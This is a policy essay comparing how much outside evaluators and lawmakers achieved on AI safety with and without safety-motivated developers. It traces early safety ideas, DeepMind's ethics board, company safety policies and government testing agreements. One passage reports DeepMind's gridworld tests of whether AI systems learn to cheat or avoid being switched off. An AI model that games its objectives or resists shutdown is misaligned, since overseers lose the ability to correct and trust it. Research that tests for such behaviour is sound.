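Developers' positions are clear enough to compare in seven of the ten cases, leaving out SB 315, SB 813 and AB 1405. On a generous count Anthropic supported five of them: SB 1047, the EU code, SB 53, the RAISE Act and "Pacing the Frontier". Three of the seven took effect, and all three were among those five. Suppose Anthropic's support made no difference and luck decided which three succeeded. The chance that all three would be ones it supported is

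(5/7) × (4/6) × (3/5) = 2/7,

or about 29%. A pattern that luck would produce more than a quarter of the time is poor evidence of anything.

The number also depends on doubtful judgments about what counts as support. If Anthropic's hesitant letter on SB 1047 doesn't count, the probability of a match this strong by luck falls to 4 in 35, or about 11%. If the letter counts but Anthropic's praise for the RAISE Act doesn't, because it came when the bill was signed, then only two of the three successes had Anthropic's support beforehand. A match at least that strong would occur by luck about 63% of the time.

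The seven cases aren't independent either. Wiener wrote SB 53 in response to the veto of SB 1047, and Hochul made the RAISE Act more like SB 53, so two of the three successes partly overlap. All seven also drew enough attention for developers to comment on them. If an author had abandoned a bill after a developer's private warning, there would have been no endorsement or veto to count.

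## AI safety norms before safety-motivated frontier developers

Anthropic already existed when lawmakers wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, so neither bill shows what outsiders can achieve without a safety-motivated developer. The best available evidence comes from the years before any such developer existed. People who disagree about which developers are safety-motivated will also disagree about when those years ended.

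### Three possible cut-offs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In 2011, Legg told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. But according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, the company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, with no mention of risk. If one worried co-founder is enough to make a developer safety-motivated, the period before such developers ended in 2010. Otherwise, it could be said to end with OpenAI's founding in December 2015 or, on the strictest reading, Anthropic's in 2021. None of these companies had a frontier model when it was founded, so each date could reasonably be a few years later.

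The table lists six efforts by outsiders, from early papers by the mathematician I. J. Good to principles researchers agreed on at Asilomar, California. AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers.

| Outside effort | Date | Developers founded later | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good's papers | 1959 and 1965 | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Idea |
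| Singularity Institute's early work | From 2000 | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Idea and research agenda |
| AAAI panel on long-term AI futures | 2008–09 | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Short research agenda |
| Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* | 2014 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Idea, plus one proposal companies could have adopted |
| Puerto Rico conference and open letter | January 2015 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Research agenda |
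| Asilomar principles | January 2017 | Anthropic | Stated principles |

None of the six gave developers a working practice that an outsider could check, so the result is the same under every cut-off, but its interpretation depends on which one is used. If the period ended in 2010, outsiders had no safety-motivated developer to work with. If it ended in 2021, they had years of friendly contact with DeepMind and OpenAI and still produced little that anyone could check.

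A 2021 cut-off also includes OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months, for fear of misuse. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI had released the model, but the practice originated with a developer. The episode supports the builders' case if OpenAI was safety-motivated; otherwise, it shows that ordinary companies sometimes hold models back too.

### From an idea to 23 principles

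Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces worry about AI back to 1951, when Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, described how this could happen. A good enough machine could design a better one, and the resulting "explosion" could end in utopia or human extinction. He wrote that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

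I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated to 1965) by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes his line that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was urging people to build the machine, and in 1965 there were no developers to whom a rule could apply.

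Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up AI, then turned it towards safety when he became worried about the consequences. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's argument and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* covers the institute's two best-known ideas. Friendly AI is a superintelligent system whose goals are good for people. Coherent Extrapolated Volition is a proposal for choosing those goals, in which the system would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Nobody knew how to turn either idea into a program, so no company could have complied with them.

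The AAAI panel had a better chance of setting rules, because its members were leading AI researchers and AAAI had asked them to consider guidelines for research and policies that might constrain autonomous systems. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported the results in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panelists doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control. They proposed telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, and they wanted more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave. They also warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day build malware that learns, and thought defensive research should start before there was any evidence of it. But the interim report contained no rules for researchers or companies.

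*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes the panel as the root of the study of that name, a long-running project based at Stanford that publishes occasional reports on AI and society.

In *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Bostrom examined how people might control a system much smarter than they are, either by limiting what it can do or by shaping its goals. Most of the book is analysis, but Bostrom also suggested a "windfall clause", a company's promise to share any profits above some enormous level with all of humanity. An accountant could check whether the company kept its promise, but the clause concerns who gets the money from AI, so a company could honor it while training a dangerous model.

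The Future of Life Institute held its Puerto Rico conference a few months later. The organizers banned the press and did not let participants share each other's talks without permission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the goal was to find promising research directions. Participants helped draft a list of priorities that included verifying that a system does what its designers specified, checking that they specified the right thing, protecting the system from attackers and keeping it under human control. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that AI leaders from universities and industry signed an open letter calling for robust and beneficial AI. The letter did not require companies that signed it to change their practices.

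### How the Asilomar principles stayed vague

The 23 Asilomar principles are closer to norms because they describe how developers should behave. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the organizers wrote them. They compiled a long list of views from existing reports, reduced it to a draft, and revised the draft after surveying people who planned to attend the conference. At the conference, small groups discussed the draft and sometimes produced competing versions of a principle. The organizers then surveyed all attendees and kept only the principles that at least 90% supported.

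With a threshold that high, 11 people out of 100 could keep a principle off the list. A rule that required any sizable group to give something up was therefore likely to fail, while a general statement could pass because people read it in different ways. For example, the computer scientist Dan Weld agreed with a principle against assuming upper limits on future AI but complained that it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, a concern he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism.

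The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) states that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". This is the principle most relevant to today's frontier developers, but the document doesn't specify which measures would be strict enough or who would decide. Another principle requires precautions "commensurate" with a risk, and a developer can always claim that its precautions meet that standard. The principle on courts is more precise because it requires an explanation that a competent human authority can audit, but it covers only AI used in judicial decisions.

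The Asilomar principle on failures says that if an AI system causes harm, people should be able to find out why. In 2017 developers often could not explain why a neural network had produced a given output, so a strict reading would have ruled out many of their products. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected that the two transparency principles were much too narrow because they covered only harm and court decisions. He expected many actions of advanced AI to be too complex and subtle for people to notice, and a rule that applies only after someone notices a harm would not cover them.

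The entry *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people as signatories, Elon Musk among them. The number of signatures shows that the ideas had become respectable since 2009, but signing a vague principle is weak evidence of what the signer would do.

### Why outsiders produced so few checkable practices

The lack of a developer to cooperate with may explain the cases of Good and the early Singularity Institute, but it can't explain the later meetings. Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the AAAI panel, worked at Microsoft. DeepMind's three founders and Google's director of research sat on the 11-member scientific committee for the Puerto Rico meeting, and Google's general counsel spoke on a panel there. These companies were willing to discuss safety in 2015, and the discussion produced a research agenda.

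A better explanation is that nothing was dangerous enough to test. Horvitz and Selman compared their panel, which also met at Asilomar, with the biologists who gathered there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA. The biologists had recently learned to modify genetic material and had paused some of their experiments, so they urgently needed rules. They agreed to match the containment of each experiment to its risk, and the next year the US government made similar rules a condition of its research grants. The AI researchers, by contrast, thought progress in their field had been somewhat disappointing.

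The biologists were doing the dangerous work themselves, which supports the builders' view that the people closest to a technology are best placed to write its rules. But they were university scientists, the rules gained force because a government funded the research, and nobody had to found a company to make genetic engineering safe.

The third possible cause is low public concern, though the evidence for it is mixed. In 2009 the panel's chairs described growing public anxiety about AI, fed by books and films, and the panelists wanted to calm it. In his Puerto Rico talk *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency and had regarded warnings from outside the field as too alarmist. Experts and politicians were not directing concern at particular companies.

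These causes are hard to separate because better AI affected all of them. Selman said many researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because machine perception had started to work. The same progress made AI companies worth founding and buying, and it later gave the public products to worry about. By 2023 outsiders had capable models, cooperative developers and an alarmed public, so their success that year doesn't show which of the three they needed.

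The years from 2015 to 2017 still provide a partial test, since some developers were cooperative while their models were fairly harmless. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, could not help anyone hack a bank or make a virus. Outsiders and developers wrote no checkable rules for such systems, which suggests that cooperation isn't enough when there is little to test. A period with dangerous models and no safety-motivated developer would be far more useful for judging the builders' claim. That did not happen before the 2010 or 2015 cut-off, or before the 2021 one unless GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3 count as dangerous.

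Researchers could run some safety tests even while AI systems were harmless. *Alphabet's DeepMind Is Using Games to Discover If Artificial Intelligence Can Break Free* (Meyer, December 2017) reported that DeepMind was using simple games to test whether AI systems would learn to cheat or avoid being switched off. DeepMind published the code, so anyone could run the tests on their own programs without its permission.

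AI Safety Gridworlds was the most checkable product of the period, and it came from a developer, as the builders would predict. But the team included Victoria Krakovna, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and helped organize the Puerto Rico conference before she joined DeepMind. University researchers could also have written such small games. DeepMind's advantage was probably that it paid a group of people to work on the problem full time.

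### How outsiders helped to found DeepMind and OpenAI

In these years developers also needed outsiders, although the builders describe outsiders as dependent on developers. DeepMind got its first large investment through a conference about the future of AI. According to LittleSis, Yudkowsky hosted the conference each year and the investor Peter Thiel funded it. Hodson reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the 2010 meeting because he wanted a minute with Thiel. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised.

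Hassabis therefore used the conference mainly to find money, and Thiel's interest was not mainly in safety. In a talk there the year before, Thiel had said he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the new technology taking too long to arrive. Jaan Tallinn, who was more worried about the risks, invested later. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund had joined the second and third rounds and ended up owning about 1% of the company. Hodson puts the price Google paid at $600 million, which would make that stake worth about $6 million. A stake that small could have given Tallinn a chance to raise his concerns, but it would not have given him control of the company.

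Outside writers had a clearer effect on OpenAI, although Musk's concern about AI predated Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Musk tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity, and the book came out that summer. He then recommended it, and in early 2015 Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Musk and Ilya Sutskever both attended the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 and helped found OpenAI that December. The conference may have brought some of the founders closer together, but Musk already had his own reasons for wanting a rival to Google.

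*Book review*, a summary of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, reports that Hassabis invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of a DeepMind safety board at Musk's company SpaceX. They listened to DeepMind's plans and then helped to start OpenAI, and Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, so the account may favor Hassabis.

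Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would develop powerful AI in a single careful team. OpenAI's founding ended that hope and started a competition. Outsiders who warned about AI had helped create two of the companies they would later ask to slow down. They did not need any developer's permission to have this influence, but they could not control how the founders used their ideas.

### The ethics board at Google

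DeepMind's founders tried to turn some of their concern about AI into a binding rule when they sold the company to Google. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported in January 2014 that Google was creating an AI ethics board as part of the deal. According to *Book review*, Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for one.

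Three years later, the *Guardian* article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* reported that senior people at DeepMind had confirmed the board existed, but the company refused to say who sat on it, what it discussed or even whether it had officially met. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the board was powerful or had never done anything.

Hodson later reported that the board had more formal power than the public knew. Before the sale, according to one person familiar with it, DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that would give the board control of DeepMind's core technology if the company built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Another source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. If both sources were right, the agreement protected DeepMind's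 technology from Google but did much less to protect the public from mistakes by the founders.

DeepMind had a more open panel for its work with British hospitals. Its members had no duty of confidentiality, which the panel's head, Julian Huppert, considered radical governance. Another member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017, reportedly because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division, and the hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts or services. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

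DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for more independence. They proposed a partial spinout and the kind of legal structure nonprofits use, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

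The builders could say that DeepMind's founders at least got Google to sign an agreement, which no outside body had managed to do. The founders had leverage because Google wanted to buy their company, but they lost much of that leverage after the sale. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and relied on its parent to cover it. It had the models and expert staff that outside evaluators lack, but it still needed Google's consent to implement its own safeguards.

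## What would happen without a safety-motivated developer

Google could overrule DeepMind's founders because it owned their company. We can judge how much a safety-motivated developer matters by imagining a frontier controlled entirely by ordinary companies. In this scenario, they would build models as capable as today's at about the same pace, but none of their founders would have given reducing AI risk as a main reason for starting the company. Their managers might still care about safety, as airline managers do, because accidents are bad for business.

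A world without Anthropic differs from one in which Anthropic exists but shuts evaluators out. If Anthropic stopped working with METR tomorrow, evaluators could still hire Anthropic's former staff, some could still take money from its shareholders, and campaigners could still ask other companies to copy its policies. But every rival could point out that even the company with the most cautious reputation didn't trust outsiders. If Anthropic had never existed, rivals would not have that excuse, but outsiders would also lack its former staff, its shareholders' money and its policies as an example.

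What would happen also depends on which companies count as safety-motivated. If only Anthropic does, OpenAI remains, and it might be more careful than it is now because some of Anthropic's founders would have stayed there. If OpenAI and DeepMind count too, much less remains. METR lists 12 reports on particular models that it produced in partnership with developers, and every one covers a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's models appear in nine and Anthropic's in five. Without Anthropic, nine of the reports would still exist, assuming OpenAI behaved the same, but without either company none would.

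### Three predictions

Holden Karnofsky comes closest to arguing that outsiders would achieve less without a safety-motivated developer. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says a frontier company can make safety measures cheap, report how its models behave, and try out policies that regulators could later require. Without such a company, outsiders would lose a partner in this work. He also told Wiblin that rivals would be pleased if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier. Rivals would have the same advantages if the company had never existed, though Karnofsky was discussing only a slowdown.

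Outsiders might instead gain independence and seek legal power sooner. This argument is a reconstruction, based largely on the ControlAI adviser's complaint that evaluators are subordinate to companies and draw effort away from passing laws. If no developer had seemed friendly in 2023, METR's founders might have spent that year lobbying for a right of access instead of negotiating pilots. Politicians might also have been slower to believe that the industry could police itself.

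A third possibility is that little would change, because incidents, customers, insurers and governments are what make developers cooperate. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* makes part of this case, arguing that similar safety frameworks at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic raised their standards, since shared regulatory pressure could have had the same effect. Extending the argument to customers and insurers is again a reconstruction. A bank could refuse to buy a model that no outsider had tested, and an insurer could demand an audit before covering its developer. In the 1860s, American insurers were already inspecting the steam boilers they covered. In frontier AI, however, there is much better evidence of pressure from incidents and governments than from insurers.

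### What ordinary companies have done

Comparing existing companies allows a rough test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks 12 published policies for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. The table combines METR's count with developers' agreements to let the US government's CAISI test their models and the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for information sharing. A dash means no information.

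| Developer | First safety policy | Elements, out of nine | Agreement with US government testers | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 | August 2024 | B+ |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 9 | August 2024 | B- |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 9 | May 2026 | B- |
| Meta | February 2025 | 9 | — | D+ |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 9 | May 2026 | — |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 8 | — | — |
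| xAI | February 2025 | 6 | May 2026 | D |
| Z.ai | None by June 2026 | — | — | D |
| Alibaba | Not among METR's 12 | — | — | D |
| DeepSeek | Not among METR's 12 | — | — | D- |

In METR's comparison of safety policies, Meta's and Microsoft's have every element that Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's have, so a company can publish a policy with the same general structure without having safety-motivated founders. Amazon's policy has no conditions for halting development. xAI's lacks those too, along with a schedule for evaluations and a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities when testing it. But METR checked only whether each element was present. The Future of Life Institute found in December 2025 that Meta's policy set too high a trigger for safeguards and left unclear who would make decisions.

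The promises made at the Seoul summit probably prompted the policies of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, but not every company that made them followed through. By late 2025, 20 companies had made the promises and 12 had published a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

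A similar pattern appears in how well companies kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies. The six that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. At least three of the six were not founded for safety reasons, so membership predicted a good score better than founding motive did, perhaps because the members are large companies with the staff to do the work. The scores don't show that the promises changed anything. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford said in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) that the companies might have taken the same measures anyway.

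The companies differ more in how soon they gave access. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed more than 20 months later, on May 5, 2026. Four days before that, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* relayed a report that the White House had asked Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model, apparently because it feared the wrong people would use the model for hacking. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A developer that expects the government to hold back its next model has a good reason to let the government test it first. The companies may have been negotiating for months before the Mythos dispute, so the timing only suggests that the dispute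 influenced them.

Government testers can get substantial access by agreement. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. Anthropic and OpenAI probably account for much of that work because they had earlier agreements with CAISI.

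Nonprofits have had more trouble getting ordinary companies to cooperate. METR has run pilots with Amazon and Meta and has had access to xAI's models, but it lists no partnership report on a particular model from any of the three. However, Google and Meta joined METR's Frontier Risk Report in 2026, so ordinary companies can cooperate in depth, though they started later than Anthropic and OpenAI.

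Developers founded out of concern for safety also get higher overall scores from the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind averaged 2.32 in July 2026, while the other six companies averaged 0.75. But the top three have unusually capable models and a lot of money, and either could explain part of the gap. OpenAI led in risk assessment, which the Future of Life Institute attributed partly to its varied work with outside testers. If only Anthropic were lost, the best performer in the area most relevant to evaluators would therefore remain.

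xAI shows how little a founder's concern can guarantee. Because Elon Musk signed the pause letter, a generous reader might call the company safety-motivated, but it got an F. If it moves into the safety-motivated group, that group's average drops to 1.90.

### Whether they were copying

Ordinary companies may have published policies and admitted evaluators because a safety-motivated rival had shown them how. If so, their record overstates what they would have done without that rival. The September pledges look like copying, since Amodei spoke first. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter shows that Hassabis, Altman, Musk and Nadella joined the call within days.

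The safety policies look less like copies of Anthropic's. Meta was the only company to base its thresholds on harmful outcomes, and xAI relied on numerical benchmarks much more than most. Both seem to have written their own policies in response to a request from governments, although Anthropic's example may have made the request easier to accept.

Google has also proposed safety norms. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Google called for frontier audits under government oversight in June 2026. In a July essay, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that the essay started talks between Google, Anthropic and OpenAI before the September pledges.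 This is good evidence that Anthropic is not the only developer with such ideas, but weaker evidence about ordinary companies, because DeepMind is safety-motivated on a generous definition.

No large American company is a clean comparison case. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and all five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on carrying out safety commitments.

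Chinese developers have weaker ties to Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China. None of METR's 12 policies comes from a Chinese company. Three Chinese companies made the Seoul promise, and METR lists all three among those that hadn't kept it. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* claims that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones, though the article was arguing for restrictions on the Chinese companies.

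This seems to support the prediction that outsiders would achieve less. But the Future of Life Institute warned in July 2025 that its index measured self-governance, which is much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and which Chinese companies rely on less because the state already regulates advanced AI. The Chinese case therefore also partly fits the prediction that legal power would come earlier, although the state holds that power rather than independent evaluators.

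Mistral also raises doubts about whether governments would fill the gap. It is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI laws, and it came last in the July index. However, the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, two months before the European Commission's powers to demand access took effect, so Mistral's score reflects what it did while it could still ignore outsiders.

### How much the law would have to replace

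A simple model shows what outsiders would need from the law if developers became less willing. Let *v* be the chance that a developer voluntarily lets outsiders examine a new model, and *c* the chance that a law or regulator can compel it to. If the two are independent, the chance that outsiders get in at least one way is

1 − (1 − *v*)(1 − *c*).

Suppose *v* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.2. The chance of scrutiny is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84. If the loss of safety-motivated developers cut *v* to 0.3, *c* would have to rise to about 0.77 to keep the chance of scrutiny at 0.84, because 1 − 0.7 × 0.23 is about 0.84. If *v* fell only to 0.7, *c* would have to rise to about 0.47. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either chance.

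The model also shows why outsiders might turn to lawmakers sooner. When *v* is 0.8, raising *c* by 0.1 adds only 0.02 to the chance of scrutiny, because most developers would have let outsiders in anyway. When *v* is 0.3, the same change adds 0.07, so a campaign for legal access would be worth three and a half times as much.

It is less clear whether such a campaign would succeed without a safety-motivated developer, which can be an ally. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei followed his September essay with a second one listing five things that AI legislation should include. But Anthropic has also helped soften bills, including SB 1047. Without Anthropic, lawmakers might have written stricter bills and passed fewer of them.

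The chances of voluntary and compelled access are probably not independent either. An incident such as the Hugging Face breach can lead a developer to invite evaluators and also lead lawmakers to consider forcing it to. Both kinds of access would then tend to be more likely after an incident and less likely when nothing has gone wrong. In the extreme case, compelled access would work only on developers that would have cooperated anyway, so the chance of scrutiny in the first example would be 0.80, the same as without any law.

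A more serious problem is that the formula leaves out the quality of access. It counts a day spent reading documents the same as the employee-like access for METR that Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Brundage and colleagues would not count the day of reading as a frontier audit, because their definition requires deep access to non-public information.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that voluntary access reveals 90% of what evaluators need to know, compelled access reveals 50%, and evaluators with both use the better one. With *v* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.2, they learn on average

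0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74,

or 74% of what they need. If *v* falls to 0.3, even a law that always worked would give them only

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62.

No increase in *c* could make up the loss. But if compelled access revealed 90% and voluntary access 50%, *c* would only have to rise to about 0.47. Illinois's audits of company documents are closer to the case where no increase would be enough. The Commission's power to demand model weights is closer to the 90% case, although its experts may be able to tell the public very little.

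### Staff, money and adoption

The careers of METR's and the UK institute's staff suggest that evaluators could still recruit engineers from ordinary developers, but might have to teach them more of the safety work. Some experts in other fields would stay outside the industry, because universities would have one fewer competitor for them. Hashim reports that the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas recently left academic jobs for Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median pay of American professors in fields such as economics and philosophy. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind hire these experts too, and Dean Ball, who recently joined OpenAI, argues that people can't see the most advanced work unless they join a developer. Other developers would probably take over much of the hiring, while outside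 bodies would keep a few critics who knew less about what happens inside the companies.

Funding would change more. Anthropic's planned fund and its founders' pledges would not exist, nor would the money that Moskovitz and Tallinn made from its shares. Their earlier fortunes from Facebook and Skype would remain, as would most of the supporters METR names. Anthropic's investors might have made as much from another AI company, but that company's employees would be less likely to give to AI safety, because fewer of them would have joined out of concern about it. The OpenAI Foundation would still have its money if only Anthropic were missing, but under the wider counterfactual the foundation would not exist, because it depends on OpenAI having begun as a nonprofit. METR could still get free tokens from other developers, such as xAI.

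Every developer could still refuse a voluntary norm, but outsiders would lose an early adopter that worked out the details with them and showed that a company could follow the norm and still compete. Outsiders could do some of that work themselves. METR has written example safety frameworks, including one for companies that haven't reached the frontier, so a developer would not have to start from scratch. Outsiders would find it harder to prove that a competitive company could follow the norm. Google or Microsoft could provide that proof, but both published safety policies only after governments had asked for them, so outsiders would probably have had to persuade a government first.
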